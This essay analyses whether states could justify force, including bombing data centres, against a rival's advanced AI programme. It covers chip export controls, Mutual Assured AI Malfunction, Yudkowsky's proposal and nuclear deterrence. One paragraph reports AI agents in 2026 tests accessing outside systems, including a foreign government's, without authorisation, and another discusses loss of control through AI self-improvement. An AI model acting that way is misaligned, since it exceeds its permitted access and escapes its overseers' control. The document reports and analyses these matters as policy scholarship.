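Those who favour controlling chips reply that the chokepoint is real. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Few nuclear materials have ever had such a concentrated supply. The controls also seem to be holding back Chinese developers, who still rely heavily on American chips and still trail by several months, although Vaynman and Volpe cite the success of one of them, DeepSeek, as a sign that the controls have failed.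 Controls can be useful without being perfect, and the nuclear regime has had failures too. In the 1980s and 1990s the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

It is less clear how long the chokepoint will last. A politician who opposes the new bills writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He blames export controls, and recalls that American limits on satellite exports in 1998 led foreign companies to design satellites without American parts. If his figures are right, Chinese supply is growing fast, but they don't measure the chips' quality, and China might have built up its own industry without the controls. China's supply of foreign chipmaking machines is also not fully cut off, since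 ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Hatz defends the nuclear analogy differently. She finds that many of its uses do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology, although critics often reject the analogy because the two differ. Researchers can use it as a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, as a warning about plans that failed, and as a way to make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. For export controls, chips likewise need to resemble uranium only in that a few suppliers can deny them to others. On present evidence suppliers partly can, so the analogy gives some support to such controls.

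Non-proliferation reasoning gives much less support to force. The argument that states may bomb a forbidden AI programme because they have bombed forbidden nuclear ones works only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in other respects, including a recognisable danger point and a prohibition that the target has accepted. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might one day give AI the all-or-nothing value of a nuclear weapon, though they call the concept unproven. Even if it did, there would still be no prohibition that the target had accepted.

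### From controlling supplies to using force

American export controls on advanced chips are less like the NPT than like the Cold War embargo that Western governments imposed on the Soviet bloc, because the country they target never agreed to them. The United States may refuse to sell to China, but China has never promised not to buy, make or use advanced chips, so it does the United States no wrong by finding another source. A smuggler who takes Nvidia chips to China does break American law, and the American government can prosecute him or blacklist his company. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Match Act would compel even American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

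The US government also adjusts its export controls to suit its relations with China. The November rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips to China in order to avoid a "blow up" between the two countries. A government may bargain with its export rules, but it can hardly treat a breach of them as grounds for war when it was prepared to relax them ten months earlier.

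No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI model a state may build. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves out national defence. China took no part in negotiating it. A state that trained a superintelligent model in its own data centres would be in much the same position as India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it tested a bomb in 1974. The state's neighbours might be alarmed, but they could not accuse it of breaking a treaty.

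To make such a promise, states would have to agree on which models are too dangerous, who would measure them, and whether the countries already ahead could keep what they had. They would also have to agree on what should happen to a violator, a question the NPT leaves to the Security Council. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far, without any prior agreement on these questions.

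## What is the case for treating a rival's advanced AI as a cause for war?

Neither the United States nor China has broken a treaty by building powerful AI, so any case for using force against either country's programme has to rest on the danger alone. Writers have made two such arguments. The dominance argument is that a rival could control a superintelligent AI and use it to subdue other states. The loss-of-control argument is that nobody could control the AI, and it would endanger everyone, including its builders.

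### The dominance argument

The dominance argument needs four premises:

1. A rival that alone had superintelligence could end another state's independence.
2. The rival could not make a credible promise not to do so.
3. After a certain point in the rival's progress, the threatened state could no longer resist.
4. Before that point, force could stop the rival at a lower expected cost than any other choice.

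If all four are true, a government has a strong reason to treat a rival's approach to that point as a cause for war, even if the rival has not attacked anyone.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the first three premises in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They argue that a state with the only superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might undermine nuclear deterrence. They think an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example.

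They expect the point of no return to come through "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had doubted that either the United States or China could get a decisive lead, because the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the first state to achieve recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

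The argument fails if any premise is false. Germany could easily overrun Luxembourg, but Luxembourg does not plan to bomb German arms factories, because it trusts Germany and has allies. If a state could still resist later, it could safely wait to see how its rival behaved.

Advocates say least about the fourth premise. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks it has a 20% chance of losing its independence to a rival's AI if it does nothing. Bombing the rival's data centres would cut that to 10% but carry a 5% risk of nuclear war. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, bombing leaves it with a 15% chance of disaster, which is better than 20%. But suppose that negotiation, backed by a threat of cyber sabotage, would cut the chance of losing its independence to 12% with a 1% risk of nuclear war. The total is then 13%, so the government should not bomb. A defence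 of force that compares it only with doing nothing is therefore incomplete.

Any state that falls behind can use the argument. TechRadar's reporter asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres for its own preservation. If the four premises are true, China might be justified, and probably sooner than the United States would be in attacking China, because the Americans are ahead. In July 2026 President Trump told reporters that America's goal must be "to dominate the future" and that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes these remarks with concern. They are a politician's boasts and prove nothing about American plans, but they could make the second premise easier to believe for a Chinese official who already distrusted American promises.

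An American who accepts the argument as a reason to attack China also has to accept it as a reason for China to attack the United States, though this symmetry does not refute any of the premises.

### The loss-of-control argument

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a builder might be unable to control the result of a recursion, because AI systems would design their successors with very little human supervision. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning pioneer of machine learning, who says that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. They add that even the builder's allies would have good reason to be alarmed.

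The two arguments rest on opposite assumptions about whether the state that builds the AI can control it. That state could use the AI to dominate others only if it had control. A government that is unsure whether the builder will keep control may fear both domination and loss of control.

| | Dominance | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | The builder's rivals | Everyone |
| Do the builder's intentions matter? | Yes | Very little |
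| Would a credible promise of peaceful use help? | Yes | No |
| Could the attacker build the same AI instead? | Yes, from its own point of view | Only if it could control the AI better |

The last row offers a way to test whether an attacking government is sincere. If it bombed a rival's data centres for fear of uncontrollable AI, and then built the same AI with the same methods, it would have changed only who caused the disaster. If its real worry is loss of control, the remedy is a limit that also binds the attacker.

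During tests in 2026, AI agents (AI programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves) accessed outside systems, including a foreign government's, without authorisation. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot always contain the systems they test, and that the resulting harm can cross borders. But the intrusions were limited, and the agents did not permanently escape human control. There is no public evidence that any government ordered the intrusions.

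States already have peaceful ways to deal with accidents of this kind. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada demanded about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. A state harmed by another country's AI can likewise protest, demand compensation and ask for better safeguards. To justify war, it would have to show that something far worse was coming and that the other government could not or would not prevent it, and a break-in by a test agent does not show either.

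### Enforcing a halt

The best-known call for force against AI is based entirely on the risk of losing control of it. In March 2023, prominent researchers signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was much too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

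Yudkowsky also wrote that preventing human extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He meant that states should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban. Some readers concluded that he wanted nuclear strikes, which he denied.

This follows from his belief that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so on his view it is the lesser disaster. But for someone who put the chance of extinction at 1%, even an airstrike that removed the whole danger would justify at most a 1% risk of an equally bad disaster, and an airstrike on one country could not remove the whole danger.

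MIRI researchers have since turned the idea into a draft treaty. The November 2025 version would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to put any cluster of more than about 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility, whereas the American export rule of November 2026 allows about 750. Members could respond to a suspected superintelligence programme with sanctions, cyber sabotage and, in extreme cases, military force to destroy the hardware.

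Such a treaty would be fairer than an attack by one frightened state because it would set the rule in advance, apply it to the enforcers too, and replace one government's suspicions with shared inspection. But it would do little to make war between the great powers less dangerous. If the United States and China both joined and complied, the likely targets of force would be weaker countries. If either refused to join, the others could enforce the ban on it only by attacking a nuclear power that had never agreed to the treaty.

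### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Yudkowsky's plan requires a treaty before anyone uses force. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, thought states would not wait for one. In March 2025 they published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predicted that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, a situation they called MAIM. They thought sabotage was easy enough that MAIM already described the position of the leading AI powers. They recommended that governments make the threat predictable by explaining what would provoke them, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals verify what they are doing.

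A worried state would escalate its sabotage in steps, beginning with espionage, then covertly disrupting training, then openly attacking data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons. If that failed, according to the paper, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters". The wording forecasts what leaders might do without advising it.

A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post about the proposal, praised its candour about missile strikes but complained that it presented a desired outcome as "inevitable to happen". He worried about a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is reasonable, because a government told that its rivals will certainly sabotage its best AI project has a reason to hide the project and prepare sabotage of its own.

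Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also treats MAIM as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop one another. There is little evidence for this so far. Nobody has publicly shown that a state has sabotaged a rival's most advanced AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence. Iran's drones did hit commercial data centres, but *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, points out that this happened during hostilities that were already under way. Defenders of MAIM can reply that no project has yet come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack. That is fair, but it makes MAIM a prediction about a future crisis rather than a description of what states do now.

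### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. MAD works by threatening retaliation, so both sides keep their weapons but don't use them unless attacked. Under MAIM, a state would use sabotage before any attack to stop its rival from acquiring a capability.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and use it to answer some of their critics. Wildeford and Delaney had objected that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it, and that retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of losing a project can deter its builders even if they would never learn who was responsible.

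Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say that states would act against projects they saw as imminent threats. But the rival would be close to gaining a new capability, not to attacking, so most such sabotage would be preventive. Later events have also weakened the comparison with Iran. They published it in September 2025, after the first bombing campaign. Five months later the United States and Israel attacked again, and by November 2026 inspectors could not say where Iran's enriched uranium was.

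MAIM may also deter less well than MAD, because a state that starts a nuclear war under MAD can expect to lose everything, while a state that defies MAIM may lose only its AI project. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues point out that the state would lose the same project by stopping voluntarily, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft treaty, also doubts that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a determined rival.

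Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if others threatened to attack only the riskiest ones. These benefits are much smaller than preventing superintelligence, and they would not help a state that believed its independence was at stake.

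Mild sabotage could also reveal a rival's intentions, they argue. If the rival responded by heavily protecting its data centres and refusing to negotiate, others would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider going further. But a peaceful state that had just suffered sabotage would also have reason to protect its data centres. Suppose 80% of aggressive states would do so, and 50% of peaceful ones. A government that had put the chance that its rival was aggressive at 20% should then raise it only to about 29%. A refusal to negotiate would be some further evidence of aggression, but a state under attack may have defensive reasons for that too.

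### When would a rival have gone too far?

Several critics say MAIM cannot work without a clear "redline", a threshold that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose intelligence recursion as the redline. They think disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation entirely by themselves. They reject AGI as a threshold because it is too vague to shape a rival's expectations.

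Abecassis objects that recursion could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspection could support earlier thresholds if necessary. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate has much evidence. Rivals also have to be able to tell when a threshold has been crossed. From outside, a data centre where AI systems do all the research may look much like one where they assist human researchers, and many developers are trying to move gradually from assistance to full automation.

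Hendrycks and Khoja add that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where the limit lies. This comparison only partly supports ambiguity about AI, because a country that blacks out another's cities knows it has done something hostile, while an AI company that automates one more part of its research may not know that a foreign government thinks it has crossed a line.

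The same difficulty affects Hendrycks and Khoja's boldest claim, that other states can treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Rehman and his colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total power is the one coercing everyone else.

If a government announced that it was building superintelligence in order to subjugate others, many people would agree with Hendrycks and Khoja. But they also say that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and those companies usually give commercial or scientific reasons. If the plan alone counts as a bid for domination, several private firms are already preparing an act of war on their government's behalf. If it doesn't, rivals have to guess what the government intends to do with the result.

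Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. That may happen, but a state that attacked today could not rely on a norm that its victim and most other countries had not yet accepted.

They are more convincing when they say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Hidden progress, sudden breakthroughs and poor intelligence about rivals would tempt states to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They suggest that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. Clear warnings and inspection could help in such a crisis, and governments could adopt both without accepting that sabotage is legitimate.

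### What did the CNAS report recommend?

In late August 2026, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS, brought the idea of attacking data centres to a much larger audience. Stokes divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. He also lists five ways AGI could affect the balance of power: loss of control, economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political upheaval.

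Stokes makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, which do not include bombing. One is to run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from getting AGI. Others include tracking China's progress, preparing to steal or copy AGI if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with allies and China.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervention. The options he wanted officials to consider ranged from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and missile strikes, including strikes before China had AGI. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article, he thinks that states already tolerate some cyberattacks as normal practice short of war, but that bombing would cross a line the United States and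 China have never crossed. He also said planners would have to consider the risk of a general war, according to an article reproduced on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*.

Many headlines turned this into a call to bomb China. TechRadar's began "Bomb Chinese data centers". OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, called the strikes a proposal. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) came closer to Stokes's position, since he wants strikes to be considered but doesn't propose them. The summary under that headline mentioned only "preparing drills".

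Studying an attack can be the best way to find out that it is a bad idea. Robert Johnson's studies of China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 gave American officials some of their best reasons not to bomb it. But the CNAS recommendation leans towards action, because it covers when and how to intervene but not whether to. An exercise's assumptions can also determine its result. If the exercise Stokes wants assumed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the other, it would fail to test the premise that most needs testing.

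### The reaction to the report

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, with tragic results for everyone. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future. His warning about escalation challenges the claim that force would do less harm than the alternatives. His other point applies to every preventive attack, since the attacker always acts on what the target might do. To answer it, an advocate would need evidence of China's intentions and of what the AI could do, and for AGI there is hardly any.

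Chinese commentators were harsher. Global Times called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It worried that CNAS's ideas might become policy when its staff moved into government, and warned that no country's chip plants or power grids would be safe once others could label them a strategic threat. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but argued that technological competition is no reason to declare war.

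Few American advocates of force would disagree with that last sentence, but they would say they fear a threat to a nation's survival, not just the loss of a market to a competitor. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what AGI is. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons in 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a video report from a Shanghai broadcaster. He says that nuclear weapons really are weapons, while AGI will be a foundation for almost all future technology, as the internet is now, and he asks whether anyone would call the internet a weapon.

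A technology with countless peaceful uses can still help one state overpower another, so Peng's comparison does not settle the matter. Steam power ran mills and railways, and it also drove the gunboats that helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War. But Peng is right that an attack on AGI would be much more than an attack on a weapon. The same data centres might serve hospitals, banks and factories, and the attacker would have to count the loss of those services among the harms of using force.

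## Would advanced AI give one state decisive power over the others?

Britain could use gunboats to dictate terms to China in 1842 because China had no way to hurt Britain at home. Today China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons. A superintelligent AI would give either country a decisive strategic advantage only if it removed the other's nuclear threat or made that threat irrelevant.

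### Four routes to dominance

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning for why AGI would give one state decisive power, before criticising it. On this reasoning, AGI could do most or all human work, and large numbers of AI systems working together could greatly speed up growth and invention. The state that controlled them would then turn its wealth and technology into military superiority.

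People who expect advanced AI to give one state decisive power usually have one or more of four routes in mind. The leading state might invent weapons that nobody could resist. It might find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. It might paralyse the rival with cyberattacks. Or its economy might grow so fast that other countries became insignificant. Delaney mentions all of these except cyberattack when he puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 50%.

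### What nuclear weapons changed

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory of war explains why a declining state might attack, is much more sceptical. In a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, would not end the protection nuclear weapons give.

Fearon first objects to crediting AGI with any power that the laws of physics allow, because people could then always imagine a threat that has no defence. The only rational policy would be to destroy all such work everywhere. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own leaders with it. He thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligent system would still struggle to do. It could not predict a general's line of attack if he chose it by tossing a coin in private. It also could not know whether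 a war would break out in three years, because too many small events affect the answer. And a brilliant design for a drone swarm would be useless until factories had built it and an army had reorganised to use it, which takes thousands of decisions by people who want different things.

Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do what it wanted with the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons can destroy the cities whether or not the army has been defeated. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares the old kind of great-power war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, and few states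 care about anything more than their own survival.

Fearon therefore sees only two ways AGI could make it safe to conquer a nuclear power. The state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or a nearly perfect defence against them.

### Could AI make a first strike reliable?

To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). For a 99% chance of complete success, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each launcher. These figures assume that failures are independent, but in practice one good decoy might fool the attacker's system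 everywhere at once.

The attacker also could not find out its real success rate. It could test individual sensors and missiles, but not rehearse the whole attack against the real target. AGI might build better simulations, but they would still rest on guesses about what the enemy was hiding. Fearon doubts that anyone could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with so many uncertain steps.

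The defender also has cheap ways to make the task harder. It can build decoys, move its launchers at random, or keep submarines in a large lake, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them at sea. In an extreme case, it could hide nuclear devices inside the attacker's own country.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they went through the main types of nuclear force and said AI looks most promising against mobile launchers, because it is good at searching huge numbers of satellite images and can be trained on pictures from China's military parades. But the defender can cover roads with netting, which takes no advanced technology.

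Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. AI might combine sonar readings with magnetic measurements and satellite images of faint wakes, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, according to Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

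*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a January 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues, supports the idea that hiding can keep up with finding. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire, Burdette and colleagues expect AI to improve the search for military targets, but also to help armies carry out more sophisticated deception. They say armed forces will have to invest in it for this to happen.

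### Missile defence and cyberattack

A defence against a full Russian or Chinese attack would have less than 30 minutes to track perhaps hundreds of missiles, pick out the warheads from the decoys and hit them in space. AI could help track the missiles and identify the warheads. But decoys are usually cheaper than interceptors, and a rival could run misleading missile tests to corrupt the AI's training data. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

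Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by other means. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and asks why they could not do the same with small nuclear devices. He appears to doubt that AGI would detect all the smuggling as well.

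An attacker might instead try to stop the rival from giving the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a rival's nuclear command and communications, though its chances of success are very uncertain. American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, and some of them are bound to have flaws. Breaking the link between leaders and their weapons might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy the launchers. But the attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

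Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were killed. Governments can also disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and send orders using codes printed on paper. A cyberattack on power stations and banks could do terrible damage, but it would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact and give the victim a reason to threaten to use them.

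### What would a much larger economy buy?

Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and AI raises one's growth to 30% a year while the other grows by 3%. After ten years, the first economy would be about ten times as large as the second. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, by Winter-Levy's figure, and the United States still cannot force Russia to give up anything its leaders regard as vital. Sanctions and other economic pressure have a poor record against nuclear-armed states.

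Extra wealth could pay for more sensors, interceptors and submarines, so an economic lead could help produce a military one. But rivals could see such a build-up and would have years to respond. Technological superiority also does not guarantee political control, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Fearon's argument applies directly only to the nine states that have nuclear weapons. The rest would have to rely on allies or on the leading state's good behaviour, and AI might well give that state decisive power over some of them. Nuclear weapons also protect a country's survival better than its distant interests. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, but he is less confident about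 this than about nuclear deterrence.

In the bargaining theory of war, even a partial shift in power can cause a war. China might fear losing any chance of taking Taiwan, and the United States might fear losing the ability to defend it. Both fears are more realistic than a fear of conquest, but they are much weaker reasons to bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

### What if AI develops too fast for countermeasures?

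Most of the reassuring arguments assume that the threatened state has time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction. He writes that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, and compare how fast AI progress produces a military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the slower state is vulnerable for a time. Rivals would notice a new missile shield or sensors spread across an ocean. But if a state used AI to learn more from intelligence it already collected, its rivals might not notice the change, and so would not know they needed more decoys. Such a hidden improvement seems a more serious problem for Fearon's view than an imaginary superweapon,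 because it requires no new physics and very little construction.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that, regardless of timing, combining all the data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer, however intelligent its program. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Without Geist's argument, the case against a sudden first strike rests mainly on caution, since a president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons trusting that an untested system had found every target. Armed forces also take time to change their plans and training, even after a breakthrough.

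Some leaders might accept a first strike that destroyed most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear weapons. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani in November 2025, suggested that a leader might see destroying 295 of a rival's 300 weapons as very different from destroying none. Most academic specialists reply that the few surviving weapons would still do intolerable damage. But American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is much better than losing 20, and that planning to limit the damage makes American threats more believable. AI could therefore change how governments bargain in a crisis even if it never made a first strike safe.

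Even a small chance of subjugation might seem too large to accept. One of Delaney's readers put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, but people insure their houses against much less likely disasters. However, attacking a nuclear power also risks disaster, and that risk may be no smaller. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but have only a vague idea of life after losing an AI race.

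### How quickly would a lead disappear?

A state that comes second has much less to fear if it can catch up before the winner makes use of its lead. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier, and in November Ahmed thought the lag might grow to nine. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who also contributed to the Kreps collection, assumes that armies and economies will need more than a few years to absorb AGI. If the lag stays that short and Mueller is right, China would have its own AGI long before American forces had made full use of theirs.

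That comfort depends on AI research not speeding up too much. Imagine that two countries follow the same path, one of them eight months behind, and that each major advance takes 12 months. The leader is never more than one advance ahead. Now suppose that each advance makes AI better at AI research, so that the next takes half as long: 12 months, then six, then three, and so on. After a little over 23 months the leader has made five advances and the follower, still only eight months behind, has made one. If the leader could turn its extra advances into military power before the follower caught up, its small lead might become permanent.

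The public evidence does not show this happening yet. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months for 2023 to 2025, which is close to CAISI's figure for 2026, although the two used different methods. As the example shows, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays steady. But the gap in test scores that China Daily reported in 2026 was the smallest on record, though such scores can understate the real difference.

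All these figures describe released models. A developer whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reason to keep its best systems private, which would also stop rivals from learning from them. ChinaTalk estimates that the Chinese lag would be 13 to 14 months without such learning, which gives a rough idea of the effect. The figures also come from a period in which people still direct most AI research, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if AI did nearly all of it.

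Even then, progress might not keep accelerating. AI researchers would need chips to run their experiments, and a million extra researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would. If chips are the limit, the American advantage in compute, estimated earlier at roughly 16 to one, could matter more than an eight-month lead. A Chinese government worried about permanent American dominance would then have more reason to watch the supply of chips than to watch the latest test scores.

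### Real and perceived power

Even if Fearon is right that superintelligence could never safely disarm a nuclear power, a government that believed otherwise might still go to war. Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the true pace and effects of AI progress than on what leaders believe about them. The mistaken belief that Saddam still had a nuclear programme helped lead to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, 12 years after the programme had ended.

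Fear alone is not enough to start a war, however. In Mueller's account, AI must give leaders a motive for using force, and they must then decide that force is worth the risks. In 2025 he published an article with Zachary Burdette and two other colleagues titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. A Chinese leader might be convinced that American superintelligence would be a catastrophe for China and still hold back, because bombing American data centres could cause a worse one sooner.

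False beliefs can also raise the risk of nuclear war without anyone attacking a data centre. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a report's warning that a system for tracking nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". According to the report, a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that already did. A state that thought its weapons were exposed might build more of them, or let junior commanders launch them if they lost contact with the capital. Such steps make a disarming strike harder but an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely even if leaders come to believe it has a better chance of success. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

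What Chinese leaders believe about AGI is uncertain. CNAS judges that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. Mueller adds that China may be content to let the United States go first and then copy what works. A government with that plan would have little reason to attack unless it became convinced that the country in second place would never get the chance to catch up. Whether or not that belief is true, American politicians and AI executives argue for it when they say that the winner of the race will dominate the world.

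## Could an attack stop an AI programme, and what would follow?

A government convinced that it would never catch up would still need an attack that worked. It would have to find the dangerous project, judge how close it was to success, destroy something essential to it, and stop its owners from starting again. If the attack failed, the government could be at war with a nuclear power that still had its AI.

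### Finding the project

Intelligence agencies can spot data centres from satellites and estimate how many chips a country buys. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that this evidence is a poor guide to a rival's progress. A better algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data can matter as much as more chips, and satellite images don't show any of these advances.

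His main example is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that startled American officials and investors in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing than its American competitors. The example is weaker than it looks because R1 did not put China ahead. DeepSeek had also published a detailed report on the model underlying R1 in December 2024, so anyone who followed the technical literature had some warning. Governments evidently overlook even public advances in method, but that doesn't mean a rival could hide a decisive lead.

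AI development is also spread out. By Arnold's count, at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Wildeford and Delaney, of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might learn to train one model across many scattered data centres, or build underground.

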